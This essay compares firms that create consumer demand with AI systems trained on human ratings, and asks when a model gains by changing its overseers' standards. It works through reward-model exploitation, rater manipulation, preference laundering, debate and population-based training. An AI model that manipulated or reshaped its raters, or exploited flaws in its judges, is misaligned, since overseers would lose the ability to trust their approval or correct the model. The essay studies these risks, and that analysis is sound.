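# Where the comparison between firms that create demand and AI systems that shape their overseers breaks down

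## The comparison and where it could fail

Demand creation is a seller's effort to change what buyers want rather than meet wants they already have. A company creates demand when, for example, it persuades people that a kitchen is incomplete without a second coffee machine. Economists have debated since at least the 1950s how common this is and how much it matters. More recently, some writers on AI safety have argued that because firms under pressure to sell found ways to change their customers, AI systems under pressure to please may end up changing the people who judge them.

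An AI system's overseers are the people, groups or other models whose judgment decides how developers reward or correct the system and whether they keep it in use. Overseer shaping is conduct by the system that changes its overseers' beliefs or standards in a way that makes their approval easier to get. It doesn't have to be intentional or harmful. A diagnostic system that teaches doctors to trust a better test, for example, has also shaped its overseers. "Judge" means whoever the seller or the system must satisfy, whether a buyer, user, rater or overseer.

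The comparison could fail in four places. Firms usually have rivals, whereas a single training process may be the only thing shaping a given set of overseers. Buyers are numerous, differ in taste and can stop dealing with a supplier, whereas a few dozen people may set the standard for a system that millions use. Companies learn slowly from sales figures, while training quickly adjusts a model based on scores. Courts can fine a company but not a model. It is not obvious in advance that all four differences have effects in the same direction.

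### Training on human ratings

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a plain account of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to fit a language model to human judgment. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Because human time is expensive, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' picks and uses it in their place. Its score for an answer is the reward. In the usual statistical form, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer, so a lead of one point means a chance of about 73 percent. The first model then writes answers and the reward model scores them. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains how an algorithm then adjusts the first model's parameters slightly to make preferred answers more probable and others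 less probable. Gradient pressure is the accumulated force of these small changes. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, as *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training counts reward for a given action. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats an episode as one prompt and one answer, and calls this common in the field.

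Not all training works this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, covers newer variants in which another AI system supplies the feedback, or in which the reward is based on answers that a procedure can verify. When a program checks a sum, there is no one whose standard the system could change, though it may be able to exploit a flaw in the program. The precedent applies to the remaining cases, where the reward depends on someone's opinion.

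### Where the precedent comes from

The corporate half of the comparison goes back to the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), who argued in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, that in a rich society the process that satisfies wants increasingly creates them as well. This happens passively when people want what their neighbours buy, and deliberately through advertising and salesmanship. Galbraith wrote that "their central function is to create desires", and in a later edition he put American advertising spending in 1987 at about 110 billion dollars.

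Economists defended ever higher production on the ground that it met urgent wants. Galbraith replied that this defence fails if production created the wants. Suppose demons torment a man every morning with a passion for silk shirts. He has good reason to look for shirts. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and each new shirt stirs them up further, he might do better with fewer demons. Friedrich Hayek answered in 1961 that Galbraith's conclusion did not follow, but the narrower logical point applies equally to AI. The more a system has shaped the standard by which people judge it, the weaker their approval is as evidence that it is good.

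Galbraith's *The New Industrial State* (1967) added a motive. A new car takes years and a great deal of money to bring to market, and a company that has made that commitment cannot leave the sale to chance. So the large producer sets out to control its markets and "to bend the customer to its needs". His son, the economist James K. Galbraith, contrasts two sequences in The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic*. In the "accepted sequence", consumer preferences come first and firms adapt to them. In the "revised sequence", the firm starts from what it can build, then uses its advertising and consumer-finance staff to make sure the product sells. He judges that firms manage demand with considerable but imperfect success.

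Galbraith confined his argument to large corporations, and noted that at the end of 1974 the 200 largest American manufacturers held two thirds of all manufacturing assets. His version of the precedent therefore already involves concentrated power, which makes the contrast between many rival firms and one AI optimizer less sharp than it looks. He also thought persuasion depended on the person being persuaded. Nobody can talk a hungry, sober man into spending his last dollar on anything but food, while a comfortable person choosing between an electric razor and an electric toothbrush is open to suggestion. The AI equivalent of the comfortable person would be an overseer who does not already know what a good answer looks like, which is often the case when the work is difficult.

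The AI half of the comparison comes from several authors, whose claims differ. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers the algorithms that choose what social media users see. Developers typically build them to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell says the best strategy for this is to change users' preferences so that their clicks become more predictable, rather than to show them what they like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He also lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, a much stronger claim that needs field evidence of its own. His argument about the incentive is simpler. The user's mind is part of the algorithm's environment, and an algorithm that can affect its environment may score higher by altering the user than by serving the user.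 *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) generalizes this argument, claiming that any system that maximizes people's future satisfaction will try to make them easier to satisfy.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training on human preferences, predicted that corporations will deliver value to consumers as measured by profit. He added that "eventually this mostly means manipulating consumers", along with capturing regulators, extortion and theft. His reason is that machine learning widens an existing gap between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. A company can count how many people it persuaded, but it has no comparable count of how many it helped to work out what was true. In this forecast, the firm is the AI system's user as well as an analogy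 for it, so the restraints on firms also restrain the AI for as long as they last. Christiano concedes that in the short run the result would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

Stuart Armstrong's "marketing worlds" come from a thought experiment in which a machine searches possible futures and ranks them by how well each one passes human inspection. The top-ranked future would pass easily, but it might be dreadful to live in. This could happen without a malicious designer. Searching more futures turns up better candidates, but it also makes it more likely that the top one only looks good to the inspector. Armstrong suggested searching less hard, for example by picking at random among futures that are merely acceptable.

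*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the phrase "preference laundering" for a system that gradually moves its users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve them. The paper explicitly compares this with traditional advertising and finds that advertising has to appeal broadly, while a model that has learned one person's values and weak points can fit its message to that person.

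### Exploiting a weakness and changing a standard

These claims conflate two things a seller or a system can do to a judge. Exploiting a weakness means winning approval through a flaw the judge already has, without changing the judge's standards. Changing a standard means altering what the judge will approve of later. A cereal maker exploits a weakness when it puts less cereal in the same size of box, and a customer who notices is annoyed because her standards are the same as before. If the company instead convinces a generation that breakfast means cereal, it has changed a standard, and its customers don't object because they now judge breakfast by the new one.

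Most of the documented problems with reward models are cases of exploitation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested whether reward models and AI evaluators favor flattery, padding, vagueness and other surface features. They preferred structured responses 89.5 percent of the time and wordier ones 60.1 percent of the time. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of the trained models and at −0.12 with those of humans. A language model trained to satisfy such a judge will learn to pad its answers, but nobody's idea of a good answer has changed, and human raters would still mildly dislike the padding. Armstrong's marketing worlds are also mostly exploitation, although an inspector who studies a seductive future for long enough may change their mind about what is good. Russell's users, by contrast, do end up wanting something different.

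Deciding which of the two has happened requires a baseline, because people's standards drift anyway. Carroll and colleagues compare how a person's evaluations change over time with how they would have changed if the system had done nothing, and count any difference as influence. This definition is clear, but the difference is hard to measure outside a simulation. Teaching and honest argument also count as influence under this definition, so detecting influence doesn't settle whether it was bad.

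Exploitation is easier to fix than a changed standard. Once somebody notices exploitation, the developer can patch the reward model or brief the raters, but judges whose standards have changed are less able to notice the problem. Standards can also change in fewer situations. A model's outputs can't alter the standards of a reward model whose parameters are fixed, and they can't influence the raters' choices if the developer collected every rating before training began. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* calls that arrangement offline, and contrasts it with online training, where the developer gathers new preference data as training proceeds. Judges whose standards a model has changed can affect training only if it is online, or if people who have used a deployed system later rate its successor. Evidence that models exploit flawed judges therefore doesn't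 prove that they change judges' standards, and it would be a mistake to count the two together.

### When changing the judge pays

None of these writers reduces the matter to a formula. The one below is a simplification for the sake of this comparison and has no source behind it. Changing a standard costs something now and saves something later, so shaping pays when

s × V × (c₀ − c₁) × D > k × N + L

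The table defines each term and works through two cases that differ only in the number of judges and how hard each one is to change. The units are arbitrary.

| Term | Meaning | A million buyers | Forty overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | decisions at stake per period | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| c₀ − c₁ | cost of satisfying the old standard, less the cost of satisfying the new one | 2 | 2 |
| s | share of the gain the shaper keeps from rivals | 0.5 | 0.5 |
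| D | expected periods of gain before judges leave | 2 | 2 |
| N | number of judges | 1,000,000 | 40 |
| k | cost of changing one judge | 3 | 3,000 |
| L | expected penalty | 0 | 0 |
| | Gain (left side) | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| | Cost (right side) | 3,000,000 | 120,000 |

Shaping a million buyers returns less than the shaper puts in, while shaping forty overseers returns almost seventeen times as much as the shaper puts in, even though each overseer is a thousand times harder to move than a buyer. The difference comes from the ratio of decisions to judges, which is V/N in the inequality. With no penalty, the inequality reduces to s × (c₀ − c₁) × D × V/N > k. A buyer who makes one purchase per period is worth up to 2 to the shaper. An overseer whose standard governs 25,000 decisions, because a reward model applies that standard to all of them, is worth up to 50,000.

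Rivalry lowers s, the share of the benefit that the shaper keeps. A coffee-machine maker that persuades the public to want coffee machines also benefits its competitors. Without rivals, s rises to 1 and the gain doubles to 4,000,000, which makes shaping worthwhile even with the million buyers. So on this term, a single optimizer is worse than many competing firms. But competition does little to protect a small panel. In the example, s would have to fall below 0.03 before shaping forty overseers stopped being worthwhile.

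The formula represents the number of judges by N, their variety by k and their freedom to leave by D. Varied tastes raise k because no single message works on everyone, and exit shortens D. The weakest part of the formula is its assumption that the cost, k × N, rises in proportion to the number of judges. A television campaign costs much the same whether one million people watch or two, which makes mass persuasion cheaper than the table suggests. A chatbot that tailors its arguments to each user might also push k below 2, making a million separate judges worth changing one at a time. Exit complicates the comparison because a developer who withdraws a model ends the whole gain at once, which no single buyer can do to a firm. But the developer will only do so if someone whose standards have not shifted is still checking the model.

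L stands for legal accountability. With forty overseers, an expected penalty above 1,880,000 would cancel the profit. A firm that makes the profit also pays the penalty. An AI system pays no fines, so L restrains it only if its developer changes the training or the product to avoid them.

Learning speed is not a term in the inequality, but it affects whether a process that never reasons about the inequality still ends up acting on it. A marketing director can do the calculation on paper and decide, while a training process just makes whatever scored well more likely. A firm that learns from quarterly sales gets a few noisy trials a year and may never find out that a campaign changed its customers' standards. A training run gets an enormous number of scored trials. The search need not involve gradients. In a passage about AI systems that seek influence, Christiano remarks that his concern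 is the same whether the trial and error is gradient descent or engineers tweaking an automated company. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows how an evaluator's mistakes can steer a system through changes to its parameters, selection among its outputs or revisions to its standing prompts.

Fast training only helps with gains that the reward includes, though. If an episode is one prompt and one answer, softening a rater's standard for next month adds nothing to the reward for today's answer, and any approval the model gives up to soften it lowers that reward. Fast training would then teach the model to leave standards alone and keep exploiting weaknesses, which raises the reward immediately. If the episode is long enough to include the later ratings, fast training favours shaping the rater's standards instead.

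## What economic theory says about competition and persuasion

Rivalry affects s, the share of the benefit that the shaper keeps, in the inequality for when shaping is worthwhile. If rivals restrain persuasion well, an AI model with no rivals in influencing its overseers lacks an important safeguard. If they do it badly, firms were never much safer in this respect, and their record is a better guide to AI than it first appears.

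### Hayek's reply to Galbraith

The classic argument that competition restrains persuasion is Friedrich Hayek's *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), a reply to Galbraith. Hayek accepted that probably only the desires for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn their other wants by seeing what others enjoy. He denied that this makes the learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, and schools deliberately teach pupils to like literature. By Galbraith's reasoning, most of culture would be worth little, including a taste for Jane Austen.

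That part of the reply concerns the value of learned wants, and it would hold just as well in a market with one seller. Competition matters to Hayek's argument about whether producers determine wants. He wrote that every producer tries to, but that each one's success depends on what the others do and on many other influences on the buyer. The producers' "joint but uncoordinated efforts" are only one element of the surroundings that form people's tastes, and each consumer can still choose among the rival offers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, but he thought no producer could. A model that is alone in shaping its overseers comes much closer to that case.

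Hayek wrote that even if each consumer felt pressure from only one producer, the example of other consumers would soon offset the harm. This works if the other consumers are free of that producer's influence. If the same producer has reached all of them, they pass its influence on by example, and Hayek described how consumers persuaded by a producer go on to influence the rest. Likewise, forty raters who work on one model can compare notes, but they have all been reading that model's answers.

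Hayek's argument also depends on rivals influencing consumers in different directions. Suppose five makers of coffee machines each advertise their own brand. The effects on brand choice roughly cancel, but every campaign also makes owning a second machine seem a little more normal, and those effects add up. The public ends up wanting more coffee machines, even though the makers didn't coordinate and, as Hayek said, no single maker determined what people want.

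A maker that paid for a campaign only to promote second machines would keep about a fifth of the benefit, so s would be 0.2. In the earlier example, shaping a million buyers pays only if s is above 0.75, so no single maker would do it. But a brand campaign can pay for itself by taking customers from rivals, and it then changes buyers' standards at no extra cost. The inequality doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when a firm changes a standard for the sake of the later gain. If the five makers coordinate, perhaps through a trade association, they share the cost and keep nearly all of the gain, which brings s close to 1 for the group. Coordination is easiest among a few large firms, which are the firms Galbraith was writing about.

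So Hayek's argument applies best to changes in what people want that would help one seller at the others' expense. Competition does little to prevent changes that suit every seller. For example, AI companies competing to have the most agreeable assistant could all teach users to expect agreement. Competition can even encourage such changes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a 2025 experiment with simulated audiences, training models to win more customers and votes also made them more deceptive.

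### Why a rival may leave naive buyers alone

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, showed why firms often don't profit from exposing their rivals' tricks, even though doing so could protect buyers. They studied add-ons, such as printer ink, that people buy after choosing a main product. Naive buyers don't think about add-ons when choosing the main product. In one survey they cite, only 3 percent of printer owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although the ink costs about ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life.

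Gabaix and Laibson's worked example is a Hilton hotel room that costs $100 to supply. A naive guest spends another $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes Hilton to advertise the room at $80, because the extras make up the difference. A rival chain called Transparent charges $100, includes the extras, and warns Hilton's guests about the hidden charges. A guest who hears the warning can avoid those charges with $10 worth of trouble, for example by bringing a mobile phone. Hilton now costs her $90 in money and trouble, while Transparent costs $100, so she stays at Hilton. The warning saved her $10 and cost Hilton $20, but Transparent gained no business from it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

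The trick works only if there are enough naive guests to subsidize the cheap rooms. The table below applies the pricing formula to different mixes of guests, assuming competition leaves the hotels with no profit.

| Share of guests who are naive | Hilton's room price | Total cost to a naive guest | Total cost to an informed guest | Transparent's price | Informed guest chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
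| 100% | $80 | $100 | $90 | $100 | Hilton |
| 75% | $85 | $105 | $95 | $100 | Hilton |
| 50% | $90 | $110 | $100 | $100 | Either |
| 25% | $95 | $115 | $105 | $100 | Transparent |

In the top row, no guests start out informed, so the informed guest is one whom Transparent has warned. The break-even share is the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, which here is 10/20, or one half. Above that share, hidden prices can persist no matter how many hotels compete, even if advertising is free. Below it, informed guests prefer Transparent, so Hilton has a reason to publish its charges.

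The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that a competing manufacturer would advertise its low total price and drive hidden charges out. Gabaix and Laibson reply that informed customers prefer firms with hidden charges, because the fees naive customers pay subsidize everyone else. Gabaix and Laibson accept that several things weaken this effect. Customers learn from experience, and bank customers pay fewer add-on fees the longer they have held an account. Consumer magazines spread information, and if tastes vary, firms have reason to describe their extras so that people can find the ones they like. But new naive customers keep arriving, and firms keep inventing new charges.

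This creates a problem for s. In the fully competitive version, hotels make no profit whether or not they hide their charges, because they use everything they take from naive guests to lower room prices. Measured across the industry, s therefore looks like zero, yet hotels keep hiding charges. If one hotel stops while the others continue, it has to advertise a $100 room against Hilton's $80 one, and naive guests go to Hilton. For a firm with rivals, the gain to put in the inequality is therefore the difference in its profit between manipulating and abstaining while its rivals continue. On that measure, competition can raise the incentive to manipulate.

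Hidden charges exploit a weakness rather than change a standard. The result also depends on naive customers subsidizing informed ones. A chatbot company might have such a subsidy if users who take flattery at face value spend enough to keep the service cheap for everybody. A rival that warned users about the flattery would then teach them to ignore the compliments and keep their subscriptions. Without the subsidy, the warning might win the rival customers, as Shapiro expected.

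### When rivals' biases cancel

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) reach a much more hopeful result in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They prove that a person can get nearly ideal advice from several AI providers even if each has its own agenda.

Collina and colleagues set this up as a game. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will reply at any point in a conversation. Releasing a model with fixed parameters is roughly such a commitment. The user learns the rules and decides how to question the models. She and the providers then see different evidence about the true state of the world. After they talk, she acts, and each party receives a utility, a score between 0 and 1 that depends on her action and the true state. Collina and colleagues study the Nash equilibria among the providers, where no provider could do better by changing only its own rule.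 They compare the user's utility in these equilibria with what she would get from a single ideal provider that wanted exactly what she wants.

The market alignment condition is the assumption that a weighted mix of the providers' utilities comes close to the user's. With m providers, it requires that for every action a and state y

−ε ≤ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₘUₘ(a, y) + b − u(a, y) ≤ ε

Here u is the user's utility and U₁ to Uₘ are the providers' utilities. The weights w₁ to wₘ are zero or more and add up to 1, b is a constant, and ε is the largest gap that remains. No individual provider's utility has to be close to the user's.

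The proof starts from any equilibrium. Any provider could switch to the rule an ideal provider would use, and the user would follow its advice. Since this is an equilibrium, no provider gains by switching, so the weighted sum of their gains can't be positive. Market alignment makes that sum equal to the user's own gain, to within 2ε, so she can't be more than 2ε worse off than she would be with an ideal provider.

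Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this:

- The user consults every provider. If an ideal provider could lead her to the best action that the combined evidence supports, she loses at most 2ε.
- The user is fallible. She reports her beliefs honestly and tends to choose better actions without always choosing the best. She loses at most 2ε, plus an estimation error that shrinks as conversations get longer, plus log|A|/λ, where |A| is the number of possible actions and λ measures how reliably she picks the better ones. This version assumes that her evidence and the providers' overlap, so that each is worth less to someone who already has the other.
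- The user tries all the providers and then signs up with the one that serves her best. Compared with an ideal provider she again loses at most 2ε, with no further assumption about the evidence.

Their main illustration is a doctor who consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. The following numbers are invented. Half the patients need drug A and half need drug B. The right drug is worth 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. Company 1 makes A and gets an extra 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes it, and company 2 gets the same for B. The doctor will sign up with one company's model, and if its advice is useless, she prescribes A to everyone.

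Averaged over the two companies, the bonus is 0.15 whichever drug the doctor prescribes. Setting b to −0.15 removes it, so ε is zero. Suppose both models give useless advice. Every patient gets A, and the doctor's average utility is 0.5. Company 2's is also 0.5, because nobody is buying its drug. If company 2 switches to honest advice, the doctor picks its model, half the patients get B, and company 2's utility rises to 0.75. Company 1 can't win her back with slanted advice, because no advice serves her better than honest advice. Her average utility rises to 0.6, the most she could get.

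Now suppose both companies profit from A. No constant can remove a bonus that applies to only one drug, and the best choice of b leaves ε at 0.15. The theorem then guarantees the doctor only 0.3, which is less than she would get by prescribing the wrong drug to every patient. Each company earns 0.8 from useless advice and only 0.75 from honest advice, so neither has a reason to switch.

| Who profits from which drug | ε | Utility the theorem guarantees | Doctor's utility in the worst equilibrium |
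|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 from A, company 2 from B (0.3 each) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both from A, but only slightly (0.1 each) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Both from A (0.3 each) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Both from A, and a third company from B (0.3 each) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When both companies profit heavily from A, there is also an equilibrium in which both are honest, because neither can gain by becoming unhelpful alone while the doctor can go to the other. But both would gain by becoming unhelpful together, so coordination is a danger here, as it was for Hayek.

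The value of s depends more on the companies' interests than on their number. If their interests are opposed, a company that misleads the doctor loses her to its rival, so s is close to zero. If every company profits from drug A, each one keeps its whole bonus when the doctor prescribes A, so s is effectively 1 whether there are two companies or twenty. Adding one company with the opposite interest lowers s again.

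In this game the doctor's utility function is fixed, so providers can mislead her about which drug works but can't change what she counts as a good outcome. The theorems therefore cover attempts to exploit her weaknesses, but not changes to her standards. If providers could move the user's tastes towards their own, Galbraith's problem would return, because the gap ε would shrink and the condition would seem to hold more closely than before.

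Varied biases are also not enough if providers ignore one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, where the judge's utility is exactly the sum of the other two. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who assumes they are the only adviser reveals nothing, because the judge would convict by default. A defence lawyer who makes the same assumption identifies every innocent defendant but also passes off half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge's average utility is then 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. The biases cancel only if each side responds to the chance that the other will expose it. A model whose training reward does not depend on rivals would not be under that pressure.

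Collina and colleagues tested whether mixes of models match people's judgments better than single models do. For ETHICS, a set of moral scenarios, they had GPT-4.1-mini play an ordinary person and score 1,000 cases. They reworded its instructions 100 times to create 100 imperfect copies. The best weighted mix had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single copy. On MovieLens, where the target was the average rating that real people gave each film, the improvement was 71 to 75 percent, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1. Simple averaging did worse there than the best single copy. On OpinionQA, which holds Americans' answers to opinion surveys, mixes of nine language models consistently matched individual respondents better than the best single model did. In separate simulations of the game with up to six providers, the user's worst equilibrium never fell below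 the theoretical floor, and going from one provider to two usually helped a lot.

These tests support the idea that a mix can beat its members, but they do not show that the condition holds in a real market. They measure average error, while the condition limits the largest gap over all actions and states. In the ETHICS test, the person and all the providers were the same underlying model. Collina and colleagues call the experiments simple and stylized, and note that the theory requires users to draw correct conclusions from what they hear and providers to reach an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute.

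### One model for each user or one for everyone

The doctor represents a single set of interests, but real users disagree. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend the game to many users and find that the results depend heavily on whether providers can treat users differently. In the personalized version, a provider commits to a separate conversation rule for each user, as a chatbot that remembers its customers might. In the anonymous version, every user gets the same rule, as with a model that anyone can download.

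Their weaker condition requires that each provider's utility split into separate parts, one for each user, and that some mix of the providers' parts for a given user come close to that user's own utility. If this holds, personalized competition makes providers compete for each user separately, so in every equilibrium each user does nearly as well as they would with an ideal provider that has only the information all the providers share.

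Under the same condition, anonymous models can give every user almost no benefit. A provider might want to tell doctors about a drug's side effects but not lawyers. If it has to give everyone the same answers, it may tell neither. Ruling this out requires further assumptions about the conversations and a stronger condition, that each provider's utility is roughly a mix of its users' utilities. A new user with unusual interests can also undo a good outcome in the anonymous version, while existing users remain protected in the personalized version. In a test on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users, the errors for the stronger condition were about 40 percent larger than for the weaker one.

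This runs against the worry about preference laundering, in which a personalized model gradually changes a person's values, but both can be right. Personalization lowers s when rivals compete for each user and the user's wants are fixed. When wants can change, it also lowers k, the effort needed to change one judge. The theorem includes only the effect on s, so it can't show which effect is larger.

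### How alike different companies' models are

The drug companies' biases cancel because their commercial interests are opposed. Collina and colleagues also describe how biases could cancel by chance. If every company aims for what the user wants and errs in its own random direction, the average of many models will be close to what the user wants. Their proof assumes the errors are independent and shows that more than (ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ) / 2ε² models are enough, where ε is the allowed gap and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With ten actions, ten states, a gap of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, that is 415 models. A well-chosen weighted average may need far fewer, but with only a handful of companies at the frontier, we can't rely on this argument even if their errors are independent.

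The evidence suggests that AI models' errors aren't independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected from guessing. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent from guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different architectures. If that pattern has continued, the models on the market become less varied as they improve.

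The same thing happens when models act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If n judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) independent votes. With φ at 0.39, the nine models provided about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above about 2.6. Human annotators provided between 4 and 5.8 effective votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

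Choosing judges from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 open-weight models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. How often two models accept the same falsehood depends on each model's error rate as well as their similarity, and a more different partner may also be less accurate.

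Shared mistakes also limit what voting can do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, even though at least one of the models was right on 98.4 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

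Some results are more encouraging. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models failed together on 5.2 percent of questions in a mathematics test, but at least one model correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions. A user would still have to know which model to trust. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident errors on science questions, but the overlap rested on only 12 questions and wasn't statistically significant. It also points out that faulty questions could produce the same pattern.

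All of these studies measure mistakes about facts or reasoning, so they are evidence against the hope that the errors of many well-meant but imperfect models will average out. They are much weaker evidence about the drug companies, which could have opposite incentives to recommend a drug even if their models shared every factual error. The worrying case would be similar models owned by companies that all profit from pleasing users. A user who switched provider would then meet the same slant, and s would stay high for the same reason as when both companies profited from drug A.

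### Companies, copies and a model in training

Companies compete for customers but mostly not for overseers, since each company's raters spend their working day judging that company's own model. Even if rivals did share the benefit of a changed standard, shaping the forty overseers in the earlier example would still be worthwhile with fewer than 34 equally placed companies. In a related model by the economist Edward Glaeser, influencing a few officials takes fewer resources than influencing the public.

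Copies of one model are not rivals in this sense, even when they hold a million conversations at once. If the copies have the same utility function, adding more of them does not bring the mix in the market alignment condition closer to the user. When one copy makes a user easier to please, every other copy that later talks to that user benefits, so s is 1 between copies. Giving the copies different instructions creates some variety, as the MovieLens test showed, but is less likely to remove a fault that training has put into their shared parameters.

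A model in training usually has no competitor for its overseers' approval. Raters compare pairs of answers, but often the same model wrote both. If a rater comes to prefer longer answers, that model's later long answers score better and no competitor takes a share of the gain, so s is again 1. The model gains nothing if a rater becomes more generous to both answers, because the choice between them stays the same. In this setup, only a change that favours some of the model's answers over others can raise its reward.

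A developer can supply the missing rival. In AI debate, a proposal that Collina and colleagues compare with their own game, two models argue in front of a human judge who picks the winner. One model's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's tricks, and neither gains if the judge becomes easier for both to impress. The judge's standards could still shift. If both models find that confident rhetoric wins, both will use it, and the judge may come to expect it, much as five competing brands made a second coffee machine seem normal.

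## What learning theory says about rewards for changing the judge

A snack company that gives the public a taste for chilli crisps can profit from it for decades, so the campaign doesn't have to pay for itself in the first month. But a system in training gets credit only for reward within the episode, so the episode's length can matter more than how fast the system learns.

### Credit within an episode

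Suppose a judge is either demanding or easy. Good work earns a reward of 0.6 from a demanding judge and leaves the judge demanding. Shaping the judge, perhaps by arguing in part of the answer that nobody needs sources, earns only 0.4 but makes the judge easy. An easy judge gives 0.9 at every later step.

| Steps in the episode | Serve every time | Shape first, then collect | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
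| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Serve |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Shape |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | Shape |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.5 | Shape |

With one-step episodes, the system learns to serve, because serving earns 0.6 and shaping earns only 0.4. A thousand times more training only gets it to that answer sooner, since the later reward of 0.9 never counts towards the value of shaping. With two-step episodes, the same algorithm learns to shape, because shaping first earns 1.3 in total (0.4 + 0.9), while serving twice earns 1.2 (0.6 + 0.6).

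In the earlier inequality, D was the number of periods before judges leave. For a system in training, the end of the episode also limits D. Many algorithms shrink it further by multiplying each later reward by a discount factor γ. Over two steps, shaping then earns more than serving only if 0.4 + 0.9γ is greater than 0.6 + 0.6γ, which requires γ to be above two thirds. The chance that a judge will leave after the first step has the same effect, so serving is better if that chance is more than one in three.

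The example assumes that the judge changes only after giving the first rating. But a rater reads an answer before scoring it, so the answer can change the rater's mind and raise its own score. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues liken standard training on human ratings to maximizing a person's final opinion, and point out that manipulation can then increase reward even over a single step. For example, a rater about to raise an objection might drop it after reading an authoritative-sounding claim that experts dismissed it long ago. Short episodes don't remove this reward for persuading the rater before the answer is scored.

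How much an AI system can change its overseer's preferences depends on how the overseer gives feedback. The forum post *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* describes a hypothetical AI cook working for someone who prefers pizza to lasagne. If she only ranks finished dinners, a cook that always ruins the pizza may get her to settle for lasagne, but she would still choose a good pizza over it. If they cook together and talk, the cook's remarks about which dish is healthier or more popular might change what she likes. The post has no data, but its reasoning suggests that training through conversation carries more risk than training on rankings.

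### When an outer loop selects the learners

Short episodes protect less well if another process compares learners over a longer period and keeps the best ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this in two very simple test environments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve a learner's results but the learner would not learn it, however long it trained. In both tests, the hidden incentive was to accept a worse result now for an easier task later.

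The first test is a prediction task. The learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. In the second test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. Constant defection averages −0.5 per step, and constant cooperation averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so a learner that works as intended should defect, and cooperation is the equivalent of shaping the judge.

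Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these learners failed. Their own updates still didn't account for the future, but the ones that happened to cooperate had higher scores when learners were compared, so the outer loop copied them. The same thing would happen in the two-state example if a developer compared learners at the second step, when one that had shaped the judge would score 0.9 and one that had served would score 0.6. Larger populations failed more often, because they were more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying. More frequent comparisons also raised the failure rate.

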